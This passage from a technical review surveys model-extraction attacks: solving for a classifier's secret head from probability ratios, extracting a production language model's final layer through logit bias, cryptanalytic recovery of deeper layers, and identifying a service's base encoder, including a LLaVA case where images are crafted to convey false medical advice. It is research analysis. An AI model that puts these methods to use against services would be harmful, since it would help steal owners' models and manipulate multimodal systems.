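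Unlike the others, this study includes as a baseline a model that the data owner trains alone on 16 examples per class. The table shows each model's agreement with the final adapter on SST2 and on RTE, a harder task that involves judging whether one text implies another. Each attack uses a single training step with 32 examples, and in the last row the data owner adds 512 public texts to those examples.

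| What the data owner uses | SST2 (%) | RTE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own labelled examples only | 90.6 | 72.4 |
| Vectors from the adapted layers | 99.2 | 93.0 |
| Scores for each class | 93.2 | 66.7 |
| Scores for each class, with 512 extra texts | 97.8 | 87.8 |

The second row is less surprising given the number of weights to find. The adapter has 131,072 weights, which change two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices in each of eight layers. An SST2 sentence has 17 tokens on average. If the protocol reveals a vector of 1,024 numbers for every token, 32 sentences yield about 557,000 numbers, over four times the number of weights. The scores for all 544 texts in the last row come to only 1,088 numbers, which can't determine the adapter but were enough to reproduce most of its decisions. With only the scores for 32 examples, the RTE copy did worse than the model that used no answers.

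The same basic procedure also works against models that write text. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks? (2026)* compares several such attacks, three of which (SeqKD, Model Leeching and QEDKS) fine-tune the copy on the victim's responses. QEDKS also uses the responses to write its next queries. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it starts with three questions and adds 498 from templates and 499 follow-ups.

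In *Gecko*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) copied an image classifier that recognised 101 kinds of object with 94.5% accuracy. The victim had a head on a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The attacker started from the same public weights, queried the victim with ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned the whole copy on the returned probabilities. With 6,400 queries, the copy reached 93.1% accuracy.

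Wei and colleagues then changed the victim so that its head used features from 52 levels of the same frozen encoder, compressed to 104,000 numbers. The same attack now scored 85.7%, compared with 95.5% for the victim. An attacker who kept the public encoder frozen and trained only what came after it scored 83.4%. An attacker who also kept the exact public compression step and trained only the head scored 55.8%, even though the head was then the only part of the victim the attacker didn't have.

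The likely reason is that this head has 104,000 weights per class, while 6,400 queries give only 6,400 equations per class, so many different heads fit the answers equally well. An ordinary head on a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights per class. If the encoder is frozen and the service returns precise probabilities, 2,049 suitable queries are enough to solve for such a head without any training.

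## Recovering a private layer on a frozen public encoder

An attacker who can run the owner's public, frozen encoder has both the inputs and the outputs of the only secret layer, the linear head. The attacker can therefore solve for the head's weights instead of training a copy.

### From probabilities to weights

Suppose the head has m classes and the embedding e = f(x) has d numbers. For each class c, the head computes a score

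z_c = a_c·e + b_c

where a_c is a list of d weights and b_c is an offset. The service turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The probabilities aren't linear in e, but the sum in the denominator is the same for every class. It cancels when the attacker divides one class's probability by another's, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

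log(p_c / p_1) = z_c − z_1 = (a_c − a_1)·e + (b_c − b_1)

The attacker gets the left side from the service and e from the encoder. For each class other than the first, that leaves d + 1 unknowns, which are d weight differences and one offset difference. Each query gives one equation for each of these classes, so the same d + 1 queries are enough for all of them if the equations are independent.

For the traffic-sign classifier, with 512 features and 43 classes, the attacker needs 513 queries. They determine 42 × 513 = 21,546 numbers, while the head has 22,059 parameters. The missing 513 are a shift common to all classes. Adding the same 512 weights and the same offset to every class changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The attacker can't find this shift and doesn't need it, because his copy gives the same probabilities as the victim for every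 input.

This derivation comes from *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* by Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021). They call the attacker "grey-box" because he can see inside the encoder but not the head. In earlier attacks of this kind, the attacker had to choose the layer's input, for example by changing one feature at a time and reading each weight from the change in the score. This is hard to do through an encoder, because the attacker would have to find a sentence with a prescribed embedding. The paper shows that knowing the embeddings is enough if they are varied. Its proof assumes that embeddings fall at random in a cube. Real embeddings don't, but they only have to span the space for the attack to work. If they all lie in a smaller subspace, the attacker can't find the weights for the missing directions, but those weights don't affect the scores of ordinary inputs.

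### A layer with two features

With two classes, the attacker has to find one list of weight differences w and one offset difference b. Suppose the true values are w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, and he has three inputs with embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any three embeddings that don't lie on one line would work, but these keep the arithmetic short. The table shows the probability p that the service returns for the first class and the log-ratio log(p / (1 − p)) that he calculates from it.

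| Embedding | Probability, three decimals | Log-ratio | Probability, one decimal | Log-ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.498 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.498 | 0.9 | 2.197 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.498 | 0.4 | −0.405 |

At (0, 0) the weights have no effect, so the first log-ratio is the offset b. Subtracting b from the other two log-ratios gives the weights w. With probabilities rounded to three decimals, the attacker gets b = 0.498 and w = (2.000, −0.996), which is nearly exact.

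When the probabilities are rounded to one decimal, the attacker gets b = 0.41 and w = (1.79, −0.81). The first weight is 10% too small, and the other two numbers are 19% too small. Shrinking all three by the same factor would leave every label unchanged, but these unequal errors tilt the decision boundary. For an input with embedding (1, 2.6), the victim's log-ratio is −0.10 and the copy's is 0.09, so they give opposite labels.

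Rounding causes the largest errors in the log-ratio when answers are confident. A reported 0.6 can stand for anything from 0.55 to 0.65, so the log-ratio lies between 0.20 and 0.62. A reported 0.9 leaves a range from 1.73 to 2.94, and a reported 1.0 has no finite log-ratio. The attacker can send more queries, favor inputs that get probabilities near 0.5, and find the weights that best fit all the answers.

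With hard labels, each answer gives an inequality instead of an equation. In the example, the labels are first, first and second, which means only that b > 0, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b < 0. A layer with weights (1, −1) and offset 0.5 satisfies all three conditions, as do infinitely many others. More labels narrow the range but never fix the scale, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, as Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) note in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. A thief with hard labels can therefore learn where the victim's answer changes, but not how confident the victim is.

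An attacker who sees only labels can still get equations for the head's weights by finding inputs where the label flips, because the two classes' scores are equal there. With images, he can blend two photographs that get different labels and halve the interval containing the flip with each query. Ten halvings locate the flip to within a thousandth of the way between the two photographs. A two-class head on 512 features needs 512 such points, so the attack takes about 5,000 queries, compared with 513 when the scores are visible. Sentences don't blend like this, so an attacker on a text classifier would more likely train a head on the labels.

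### Frozen and fine-tuned BERT

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the algebra on SST2 and MNLI, two of the tasks from Krishna and colleagues' study. They used BERT-base, which returns 768 numbers, and a smaller BERT that returns 512. The queries were real test sentences from each task, and the service returned the log-probability of every class.

| Task and encoder | Frozen: victim's accuracy (%) | Frozen: queries | Frozen: agreement (%) | Fine-tuned: victim's accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned: queries | Fine-tuned: agreement (%) |
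| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST2, BERT-base | 75 | 769 | 100 | 91 | 1,821 | 83 |
| SST2, BERT-small | 70 | 513 | 100 | 87 | 1,821 | 79 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 43 | 1,536 | 100 | 83 | 3,456 | 44 |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45 | 1,024 | 100 | 77 | 3,584 | 44 |

(The paper's own table has the two query counts for frozen MNLI victims the other way round, but both should be twice the length of the embedding.)

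When the encoder is frozen, an attacker can copy the victim model perfectly with almost no resources. But the victim models in these experiments had little value to an attacker, since those trained on MNLI scored only about 10 points above random guessing among three classes. The result matters more for encoders that work well when frozen, such as the ViT-B/16 in Raj and Varma's experiments.

Fine-tuning breaks the method because the attacker no longer knows the head's inputs. Suppose that it has changed the embedding of x from f(x) to f(x) + δ(x). For two classes, the victim's log-ratio is now

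w·f(x) + b + w·δ(x)

and the attacker, who has only f(x), leaves out the last term. This would be harmless if δ(x) were a linear function of f(x), because he would find different weights that gave the same answers. But fine-tuning changes many layers of a nonlinear network, so no choice of weights on the public embedding can reproduce the last term in general. More queries don't average it away either, because it isn't random noise. In the experiments, returns diminished after about twice as many queries as the embedding has numbers.

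The size of the change matters too. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues varied the encoder's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Agreement was 100% at a rate of zero and fell as the rate rose.

The tasks differ because the copy is a linear layer on public BERT, so it can't be more accurate than the best such layer. The frozen victims suggest that these layers are bad at MNLI, but they are better at SST2. One layer recovered from a fine-tuned victim reached 79% accuracy on SST2, more than either frozen victim, presumably because three rounds of training weren't enough for the frozen victims' heads.

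Nonsense queries also work less well here than they did for Krishna and colleagues, who trained the whole copy. Against the fine-tuned BERT-base victim for SST2, querying with 1,536 real sentences gave a copy that agreed with the victim on 81% of real inputs, while the same number of random strings gave 63%. On random inputs, both copies agreed with the victim about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning may move the embeddings of real sentences differently from those of nonsense, so that weights fitted to one kind don't suit the other.

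Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues combined the two methods to handle a fine-tuned encoder. The attacker first fine-tunes a copy on the victim's answers, as Krishna and colleagues did. The attacker then computes embeddings with the copy's encoder and uses the same answers to solve for a new head to replace the copy's, which takes no extra queries. With a tenth as many queries as the owner had training examples, the new head raised accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of task and encoder. The largest gain was 3 points and the median was 0.3. With far fewer queries, numbering twice the length of the embedding, the new head was often worse than the old one. On AG News with RoBERTa, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 81.1%. With so few queries, the copy's encoder is still a poor match for the victim's, and because there are only two equations per unknown, its errors carry directly into the new head's weights.

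### When a public part doesn't help

The August 2026 tests of Gecko seem to show that an attacker does not always gain from using the public part of a model. Gecko is a system for private inference, which hides customers' inputs from the server. The customer runs a public encoder, encrypts the features and sends them to the server, which applies its secret head to the encrypted numbers. Every customer therefore knows the encoder exactly, and Wei and colleagues tested whether this makes the head easier to steal.

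In the 6,400-query attacks on the classifier with 104,000 features, accuracy fell as the attacker froze more of the public components. It was 85.71% when the attacker retrained the whole copy, 83.38% when they froze the public network, and 55.81% when they also froze the public compression step.

The attacker did worse because he froze the encoder weights he knew and trained only the head, with far too few queries to determine the head's weights. Knowing the encoder can't itself have hurt him, since he was free to ignore that knowledge. An attacker who retrains the whole network has even more unknowns, but he can adjust the features as well as the head.

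The number of unknowns explains only part of the difficulty. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues built a victim with about as many features as the Gecko victim, roughly 100,000, but took them all from the encoder's final level. Copies of that victim were 19 to 27 points more accurate than copies of the Gecko victim, for budgets from 200 to 5,000 queries. Features from the final level probably overlap a great deal, so inputs vary in far fewer than 100,000 directions, and a few thousand queries cover most of the directions that matter. Gecko adds features from earlier levels, which vary in more ways.

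So the public part helps an attacker if the queries can determine the private part. Wei and colleagues tested only attacks that train a copy, and none with a budget near 104,001 queries. At that point the algebra applies, and Gecko's answers suit it well because the customer decrypts the class scores with only their average removed. At their reported 2.2 seconds and 10.8 megabytes per query for this task, 104,001 queries would take under three days and 1.1 terabytes of traffic. The encrypted arithmetic is approximate, so an attacker might need more queries. Still, the low score of 55.81% comes from an attacker with too few queries and doesn't show a limit on what the public encoder reveals.

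Knowing part of the *private* model, however, made it easier to copy. When Wei and colleagues hid only some units in a model's first two layers and published the rest, copies made with 5,000 queries scored 43 to 44 points higher than copies of a fully hidden model.

### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered a language model's last layer without knowing anything about the network beneath it. A language model ends much like a classifier, with tokens as its classes. The network turns a prompt p into h numbers, g(p), and a matrix W turns those into one score per token. There are far more tokens than h; the first LLaMA models, for example, had 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096 to 8,192.

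Every list of scores W g(p) is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns. Once the attacker has scores for h suitable prompts, each new list is a weighted sum of those he has already seen. He can use the singular value decomposition to find the number of independent lists, which is h. It also gives him WG, where G is an unknown h-by-h matrix. He can't determine G from the scores, because a network that produced G⁻¹g(p) and had WG as its last layer would return the same ones. The grey-box attacker doesn't have this problem, because he knows the embeddings and only one set of weight differences fits them.

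OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let customers add a number to any token's score. The attacker adds a large number B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the likeliest token R. For each of the four,

z_i − z_R = log p_i − log p_R − B

This is the same cancellation as before, and repeating it recovers every token's score relative to R. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The models' hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which they withheld at OpenAI's request, and estimated that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block this attack or make it more expensive.

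The method needs more outputs than hidden numbers, so it fails on the traffic-sign classifier, where an attacker can't learn anything about the width of the 512-number embedding from lists of 43 scores. Knowing the public encoder makes exact recovery possible for a classifier like that.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, points out that an attacker who recovers a language model's private layer can also compute that layer's input vectors for any prompt, up to a rotation. He is then in much the same position as a customer of an embedding service, and could in principle train an encoder on those vectors.

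Computing the weights below the last layer is harder, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it. Khilar argues that a model's outputs often don't determine these weights. In a toy model with a hidden dimension of 64, the inputs varied in only 8 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output. It is unclear how far this applies to real language models, since their inputs may vary in many more directions.

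### Whole networks

An attacker who can send any list of numbers as input can test every direction, which can allow exact recovery of deeper layers. The methods extend Jagielski and colleagues' attack on two-layer networks, which recovers a ReLU's weights from the change in slope where the ReLU switches on or off. The attacker recovers one layer's weights up to scale and sign, works out the signs, and then moves to the next layer, treating the recovered layers as known.

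*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) extended weight recovery to eight hidden layers, where earlier methods had stalled at about the third. The attacker knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives raw scores that the service computes with 64-bit precision. The largest victim network had 3,072 inputs and eight hidden layers of eight units each, or about 25,000 parameters. A ResNet-18 has more than 400 times as many. The attack recovered almost all the weights of the victims with eight units per layer, and the copies' scores were within 0.04% of the victims' on 73% of the input space. Depth seems to be a bigger obstacle than size, since a 2020 attack had already recovered a shallower network with 100,000 parameters using about 3 million queries.

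Ito and colleagues used only hard labels to recover networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on pictures of digits or clothes. The copies agreed with their victims on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on real pictures.

Hard labels also increase the number of queries an attack needs. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 2.1 billion queries to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. Those layers have about 2,600 parameters. At Clarifai's 2022 price, these queries would cost about $6.7 million, compared with $1.64 for the 513 queries for the traffic-sign head.

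Most of these attacks depend on very precise answers, but many services compute at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the resulting errors by using all of the network's output scores instead of one. Each score's slope changes by a multiple of the same list of weights, so every additional score gives another estimate of that list without more queries. The improvement was clearest at 32 bits.

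*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) moves from ReLU networks to a modern language model, targeting one feed-forward block from the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The first stage of the attack alone takes 9.4 million queries. The attacker queries the block in isolation and receives 64-bit outputs, whereas a customer of a language model can only send text and read the model's final output.

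## Knowing the architecture and the base encoder

An attacker can know the design of the victim's network, the exact pre-trained weights the owner started from, and how far fine-tuning moved those weights. Knowing the design alone isn't enough to identify the weights. For example, Microsoft and Hugging Face each publish a ResNet-50 with the same kind of layers but different weights. An attacker who learns that a traffic-sign service runs on a ResNet-50 doesn't know which of the two it uses, and a head trained on one won't work on the other.

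When the encoder is secret, the attacker has no public weights to start from and knows at most the architecture. Liu and colleagues assume he doesn't know even that, but he does well if he picks a strong network. When the base encoder is public, the assumptions vary. Krishna and colleagues mostly gave the attacker the same starting weights as the victim. So did Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, whose algebraic attack also requires that the owner left those weights unchanged. Raj and Varma let the attacker use the best public encoder he can find, whether or not the victim uses the same one.

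Al Rafi, Feng and Jeon (2022), in *Revealing Secrets From Pre-trained Models*, measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights of BERT-large and of RoBERTa-large, which has the same design. They took one weight matrix from each layer and compared it, position by position, before and after fine-tuning. In the models that Hugging Face and Meta had released, weights differed by less than 0.002. In NVIDIA's, they differed by about 0.025 on average. Models from two different companies differed by 0.075 to 0.1, although their designs were the same. So fine-tuning typically moved the weights by 2% or 3% of the distance between two separately trained networks, and in NVIDIA's case by about a quarter to a third. (When the researchers repeated NVIDIA's fine-tuning with its own script, the difference shrank to about 0.001, so the released model had probably gone through some extra step.)

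Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that an attacker who identifies the base encoder has "almost similar" weights for the whole victim model. This is true, but those weights are just the public model's, and small changes to hundreds of millions of weights can have a large effect. In Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the encoder nearly doubled BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI. The base encoder is a good starting point for training a copy, but it lacks the changes the owner made by fine-tuning.

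### Are foundation models easier to copy?

Raj and Varma argue that classifiers built on foundation models, large networks pre-trained on very broad data, are easier to steal than classifiers built on older networks. Their attacker sends the victim 5,000 ImageNet photographs, receives hard labels, and uses them to train a linear head on a frozen ViT-L/16, a public image encoder with 303 million weights. The attacker holds out a tenth of the labels to choose training settings. The table shows the results for seven CIFAR-10 victims. The ResNets were pre-trained on 1.2 million images and the ViTs on 14 million.

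| Victim's base encoder | Frozen: victim's accuracy (%) | Frozen: copy's accuracy (%) | Frozen: agreement (%) | Fully fine-tuned: victim's accuracy (%) | Fully fine-tuned: agreement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 80.74 | 82.97 | 73.20 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96 | 88.92 | 77.85 | 97.4 | 94.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.24 | 81.17 | 71.56 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64 | 83.92 | 75.39 | 98.4 | 93.1 |
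| ViT-S/16 | 86.38 | 90.49 | 82.31 | 98.3 | 94.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12 | 93.79 | 91.10 | 98.3 | 91.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61 | 94.53 | 94.28 | not tested | not tested |

With frozen encoders, the copy agreed with the victim on 94.28% of images for the ViT-L/16 victim and 73.20% for the ResNet-18 victim. But the ViT-L/16 victim was also 17 points more accurate, and two accurate models have to agree on most images. If victim and copy made mistakes independently, both would be right on 92% of images in the ViT-L/16 case (0.976 × 0.945) and 67% in the ResNet-18 case (0.807 × 0.830). Images that both got wrong in the same way could add at most 0.1 points to agreement in the ViT-L/16 case and 3.3 in the ResNet-18 case. Differences in accuracy alone would therefore produce a gap in agreement of 22 to 25 points, and the actual gap is 21.

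The fully fine-tuned victims are a better comparison because their accuracies are all between 96% and 99%. The gap between ViTs and ResNets almost disappears here. The ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 victims had nearly the same agreement, and the copy matched the other three ResNets better than it matched ViT-B/16. Raj and Varma nevertheless describe these results as again showing higher agreement for ViTs. That is true on Indoor-67 (photographs of 67 kinds of indoor place), where agreement was 54% to 56% for the ViTs and 41% to 49% for the ResNets. But on Caltech-256 (images of 256 kinds of object), ViT-B/16 had 57.0%, below ResNet-50 with 60.2% and ResNet-101 with 61.7%.

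Fine-tuning also raised agreement with the ResNet-18 victim from 73% to 91%, although it moved the victim away from its public weights. How easily a victim can be copied seems to depend more on its accuracy than on its similarity to a public model, since agreement should otherwise have fallen.

The frozen ViT-L/16 victim was also at a disadvantage because the attacker used the same public encoder with the same frozen weights and lacked only the head, which had about 10,000 weights. None of the other six victims shared its encoder with the copy.

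The paper's supplement partly tests whether the larger pre-training set explains the results. It uses DINO, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained without labels on the same 1.2 million images as the ResNets. When victim and copy both used frozen DINO, agreement was 81% on CIFAR-10, 58% on Indoor-67 and 62% on Caltech-256, higher than for any ResNet copied with its own encoder. So a ViT doesn't need 14 million images to score higher on this test. However, the DINO victim was also much more accurate than the ResNets on CIFAR-10 and Indoor-67.

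Raj and Varma advise owners to choose between higher accuracy and better privacy. But their table gives owners little reason to pick a weak encoder for privacy, because the copies outscored four of the seven frozen victims. The attacker copied a ResNet-34 service with 82% accuracy and got a classifier with 89% accuracy. Agreement between the two was low partly because the copy corrected mistakes the victim made. This suits an attacker who wants a working classifier, but not one who wants to study the victim.

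The same experiments support a more modest claim, that strong public encoders help the attacker. Against the ResNet-18 victim, a copy built on CLIP reached 77.1% agreement, compared with 64.5% for one built on ResNet-34. Against a frozen ViT-B/16 that classified indoor scenes, a copy built on ViT-L/16 reached 46.8%, compared with 25.4% for one built on ResNet-34. But ResNet-34 matched or beat the ViTs against some of the smaller victims.

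### A strong encoder or the same one

In their supplement, Raj and Varma repeat the attack with the victim's own base encoder in place of ViT-L/16. The table compares agreement on the two harder datasets, with all encoders frozen, to show whether the victim's encoder helps the attacker more than a better one.

| Victim's encoder | Indoor-67: copy on same encoder (%) | Indoor-67: copy on ViT-L/16 (%) | Caltech-256: copy on same encoder (%) | Caltech-256: copy on ViT-L/16 (%) |
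| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 25.3 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 45.2 | 39.6 | 44.9 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 56.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 58.7 | 49.7 | 61.2 | 54.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 58.5 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 62.9 |

The last row describes the same attack twice, so its two-point differences show roughly how much results vary between runs. For the two smaller ViTs, having the right encoder added 5 to 9 points. For the ResNets it made little consistent difference on Indoor-67 and cost 8 to 21 points on Caltech-256. (The supplement's CIFAR-10 results are harder to use. They give the ViT-B/16 victim an accuracy of 86.93%, while the main paper gives it 94.12%.)

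Fu and colleagues got a much clearer result in the May 2025 revision of their paper. Their victims were classifiers with three-layer heads on a frozen ResNet-50 from Hugging Face. The attacker queried them with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, then trained copies that used the same ResNet-50, CLIP ViT-L/14, or no pre-trained encoder. The table shows how often each copy agreed with the victim.

| Task and type of answer | Right encoder (%) | CLIP (%) | No encoder (%) |
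| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, scores for every class | 98.2 | 73.7 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 92.8 | 69.1 | 15.8 |
| House numbers, scores for every class | 62.0 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| House numbers, hard labels | 28.5 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Food-101, scores for every class | 76.4 | 24.1 | 2.5 |
| Food-101, hard labels | 54.7 | 20.5 | 3.7 |

When trained on true labels, heads on CLIP did better than heads on the ResNet-50, reaching 98.1% versus 91.9% on CIFAR-10, 82.6% versus 67.2% on house numbers and 94.7% versus 68.7% on dishes. CLIP did worse in the attack because the victim's answers came from a different encoder.

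This is clearest for house numbers, where the copy built on CLIP agreed with the victim less often than random guessing would. Few ImageNet photographs resemble a house number, so the victim's answers to them mean little by themselves. An attacker with the victim's encoder can still learn about the victim's head from them, because he knows which features it received. An attacker with CLIP has to fit the same answers using different features, and the pattern he finds may not hold for house numbers.

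The two studies found opposite effects for a frozen ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. Using the victim's encoder raised agreement by 24 points in Fu and colleagues' experiment and lowered it by 6 in Raj and Varma's. The most likely reason is that Fu and colleagues' label budget was ten times larger. Many different heads can fit a few thousand labels, and a stronger encoder can generalise better from them. With more labels, the attacker can learn the victim's own head more closely, and then having the same features helps.

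An earlier experiment supports this. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) copied four CIFAR-10 classifiers using hard labels, with CIFAR-100 photographs as queries. They built copies of each victim on four public encoders. With 10,000 or more queries, the copies that shared the victim's encoder were more accurate than the others and agreed with the victim more often. The studies also used different heads and training procedures, so the query budget may not be the whole explanation. Running Fu and colleagues' attack with 5,000 queries would test the budget's effect.

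Neither experiment separates knowledge of the weights from knowledge of the design. The only wrong encoder Fu and colleagues tested, CLIP ViT-L/14, differs from ResNet-50 in both. Microsoft's ResNet-50 would have been a useful third option, since an attacker who knows only the design could plausibly choose it. For language models, *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* and the XLNet experiment of Krishna and colleagues had already shown that an attack can succeed with a mismatched design. The victim models in that work were fine-tuned, so even an attacker with the right base encoder wouldn't have had their exact features.

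### Finding out which encoder a service uses

The attacker may be able to learn which encoder the victim uses before copying anything. In Pre-trained Encoder Inference, a method from Fu and colleagues, the attacker has a list of N candidate encoders and wants to know whether the victim uses one of them and, if so, which.

Suppose the traffic-sign company froze a public encoder and trained a head on it. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph x and a candidate encoder fᵢ. Starting from random noise, he searches for an image x′ that minimizes

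‖fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)‖²

The result looks nothing like the photograph, but the candidate encoder gives both images nearly the same embedding. If the company uses this encoder, its head receives nearly the same input for x′ as for x and will probably return the same sign. With any other encoder, the two embeddings will usually differ, so the head may return different signs.

Fu and colleagues assume that the attacker can only query the candidates, e.g. because a company sells their embeddings. He can't compute the gradient he needs to adjust the pixels, so he estimates it. At each step, he picks 100 random directions, moves the image slightly forwards and backwards along each, and checks how the distance between the embeddings changes. Each step takes 200 queries, and each image takes 100 steps. With five matching images for each of ten photographs, that comes to a million queries per candidate,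 or about $100 at their assumed price of $0.0001 per image and $3,200 at Clarifai's 2022 price. All six candidates in their experiment were free to download, so a real attacker could have computed the gradients directly and paid only for computing power.

The victim receives far fewer queries. The attacker sends ten photographs, plus 50 matching images for each of the six candidates, for a total of 310 queries. The attacker can also reuse the matching images against any other service, because they depend only on the candidate.

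For a classifier, a candidate's score ζᵢ is the share of its 50 matching images for which the service returns the same label as for the original photograph. The attacker then calculates how far each score stands out from the rest:

zᵢ = (ζᵢ − mean of the N scores) / standard deviation of the N scores

If exactly one candidate encoder has a z-score above 1.7, the attacker concludes that the victim uses it. Otherwise, the attacker concludes that the victim's encoder isn't among the candidates.

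Fu and colleagues tested 18 services, combining six encoders with three tasks. The attack identified the right encoder for 16 and returned no result for the other two, both of which classified house numbers.

| Task and encoder | Right encoder's score (%) | Highest other score (%) | Right encoder's z | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Hugging Face's ResNet-34 | 52 | 2 | 2.04 | Correct |
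| CIFAR-10, Microsoft's ResNet-34 | 54 | 42 | 1.94 | Correct |
| House numbers, Microsoft's ResNet-50 | 30 | 24 | 1.54 | No answer |
| House numbers, MobileNetV3 | 6 | 24 | −1.94 | No answer |
| Food-101, Microsoft's ResNet-50 | 4 | 0 | 2.04 | Correct |
| Food-101, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 | 0 | 2.04 | Correct |

The method also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, a language model that answers questions about images. Fu and colleagues asked LLaVA to rate how similar each matching image was to its original, from 0 to 1. The right encoder, a version of CLIP ViT-L/14 for larger images, scored 0.73, and the other six candidates scored 0.57 to 0.66. The ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 0.61, so the test distinguished two encoders with almost the same design. The researchers then used the encoder to make pictures that look like harmless mosaics but LLaVA interpreted as false medical advice.

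### What one match proves

In the table, a score of 52% and a score of 2% give the same z-score. This is a property of the formula. If one candidate scores s and the others all score zero, the mean is s/N and the standard deviation is s/√N, so

z = (s − s/N) / (s/√N) = (N − 1)/√N

The score s cancels. With six candidates, the result is 5/√6, or about 2.04, which is also the highest z-score that any set of six scores can produce. The z-score therefore shows whether a candidate stands alone, without showing how much evidence there is for it. (With four candidates, the maximum is 1.5, and the test could never name an encoder.)

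A score of 2% is one match in 50. For the Food-101 service built on CLIP, only one of the 300 matching images received the same label as its photograph, and that image belonged to the right candidate. If matches were equally likely for every candidate, a single match would identify the right one by chance one time in six. The two matches for Microsoft's ResNet-50 are better evidence, but both would still belong to the right candidate by chance one time in 36. Most of the other successes had far more matches, so they don't have this problem.

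Fu and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.7 because a normally distributed score would exceed it by chance 4.45% of the time. That figure applies to one candidate and a known standard deviation, but the attack tests six candidates at once and estimates the standard deviation from their scores. Under the same normal assumption, the chance that one of six wrong candidates passes is about 12%.

Fu and colleagues' attack can select a wrong encoder when the right one isn't on the list, although they claim in the paper's introduction that it never selects a wrong one. When they removed the right encoder from the list for each of the six CIFAR-10 services, the attack selected a wrong one in one case. The victim in that case used Hugging Face's ResNet-34. With that encoder removed, Hugging Face's ResNet-50 scored 2% because of a single matching image, and the other four encoders scored zero. This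 gave ResNet-50 a z-score of 4/√5, or 1.79, which was high enough for the attack to select it.

They ran this test only on CIFAR-10, but the published scores are enough to repeat it for the other two tasks. Doing so adds one error, for a total of two in 18. For the Food-101 service built on Hugging Face's ResNet-50, the rule would pick Microsoft's ResNet-50, with four matches and a z-score of 1.73. When the right encoder was on the list, the attack made no such errors, even after the researchers retrained each service's head five times. But an attacker can't know whether the right encoder is on his list, and an owner may have chosen from hundreds of public encoders.

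Chen and colleagues had used the same idea four years earlier with a stricter rule. Their attacker downloads the candidates, makes 100 matched pairs for each and receives only hard labels. The attacker accepts the best candidate only if at least 30% of its pairs match, or 75% if the victim has two classes. In the main test, the attack identified the base encoder of all 126 classifiers, which were built on seven frozen encoders. Two of the seven were AlexNets with the same design but different weights. The attack still identified every base encoder with 50 pairs per candidate, or 700 queries in total, and identified 95% with ten pairs per candidate.

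The stricter rule still produced errors when the true base encoder wasn't on the list. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 18 classifiers built on an encoder that the attacker didn't have, and it identified the wrong encoder for five of them. It also identified an encoder for five of 36 classifiers that had no pre-trained encoder.

False matches can occur when a classifier gives the same label to every strange image. A digit classifier that labels them all "7" will match on every pair, whichever candidate the pair came from. Chen and colleagues added a second rule, which discards all matches on the most common label and requires at least seven other matches. With ten pairs per candidate, only 32 of the 126 classifiers passed, and the attack identified the right encoder for all 32. With 50 pairs, 125 passed, again without errors. All these tests included the true encoder among the candidates,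 so they don't show how well the rule prevents errors when the true encoder is missing. The rule would at least have rejected an identification that depends on one match.

### When the owner has fine-tuned the encoder

All 18 classifiers in Fu and colleagues' experiment had frozen encoders. Fine-tuning the encoder should make identification harder, because two images with the same embedding under the public encoder may have different embeddings under the victim's.

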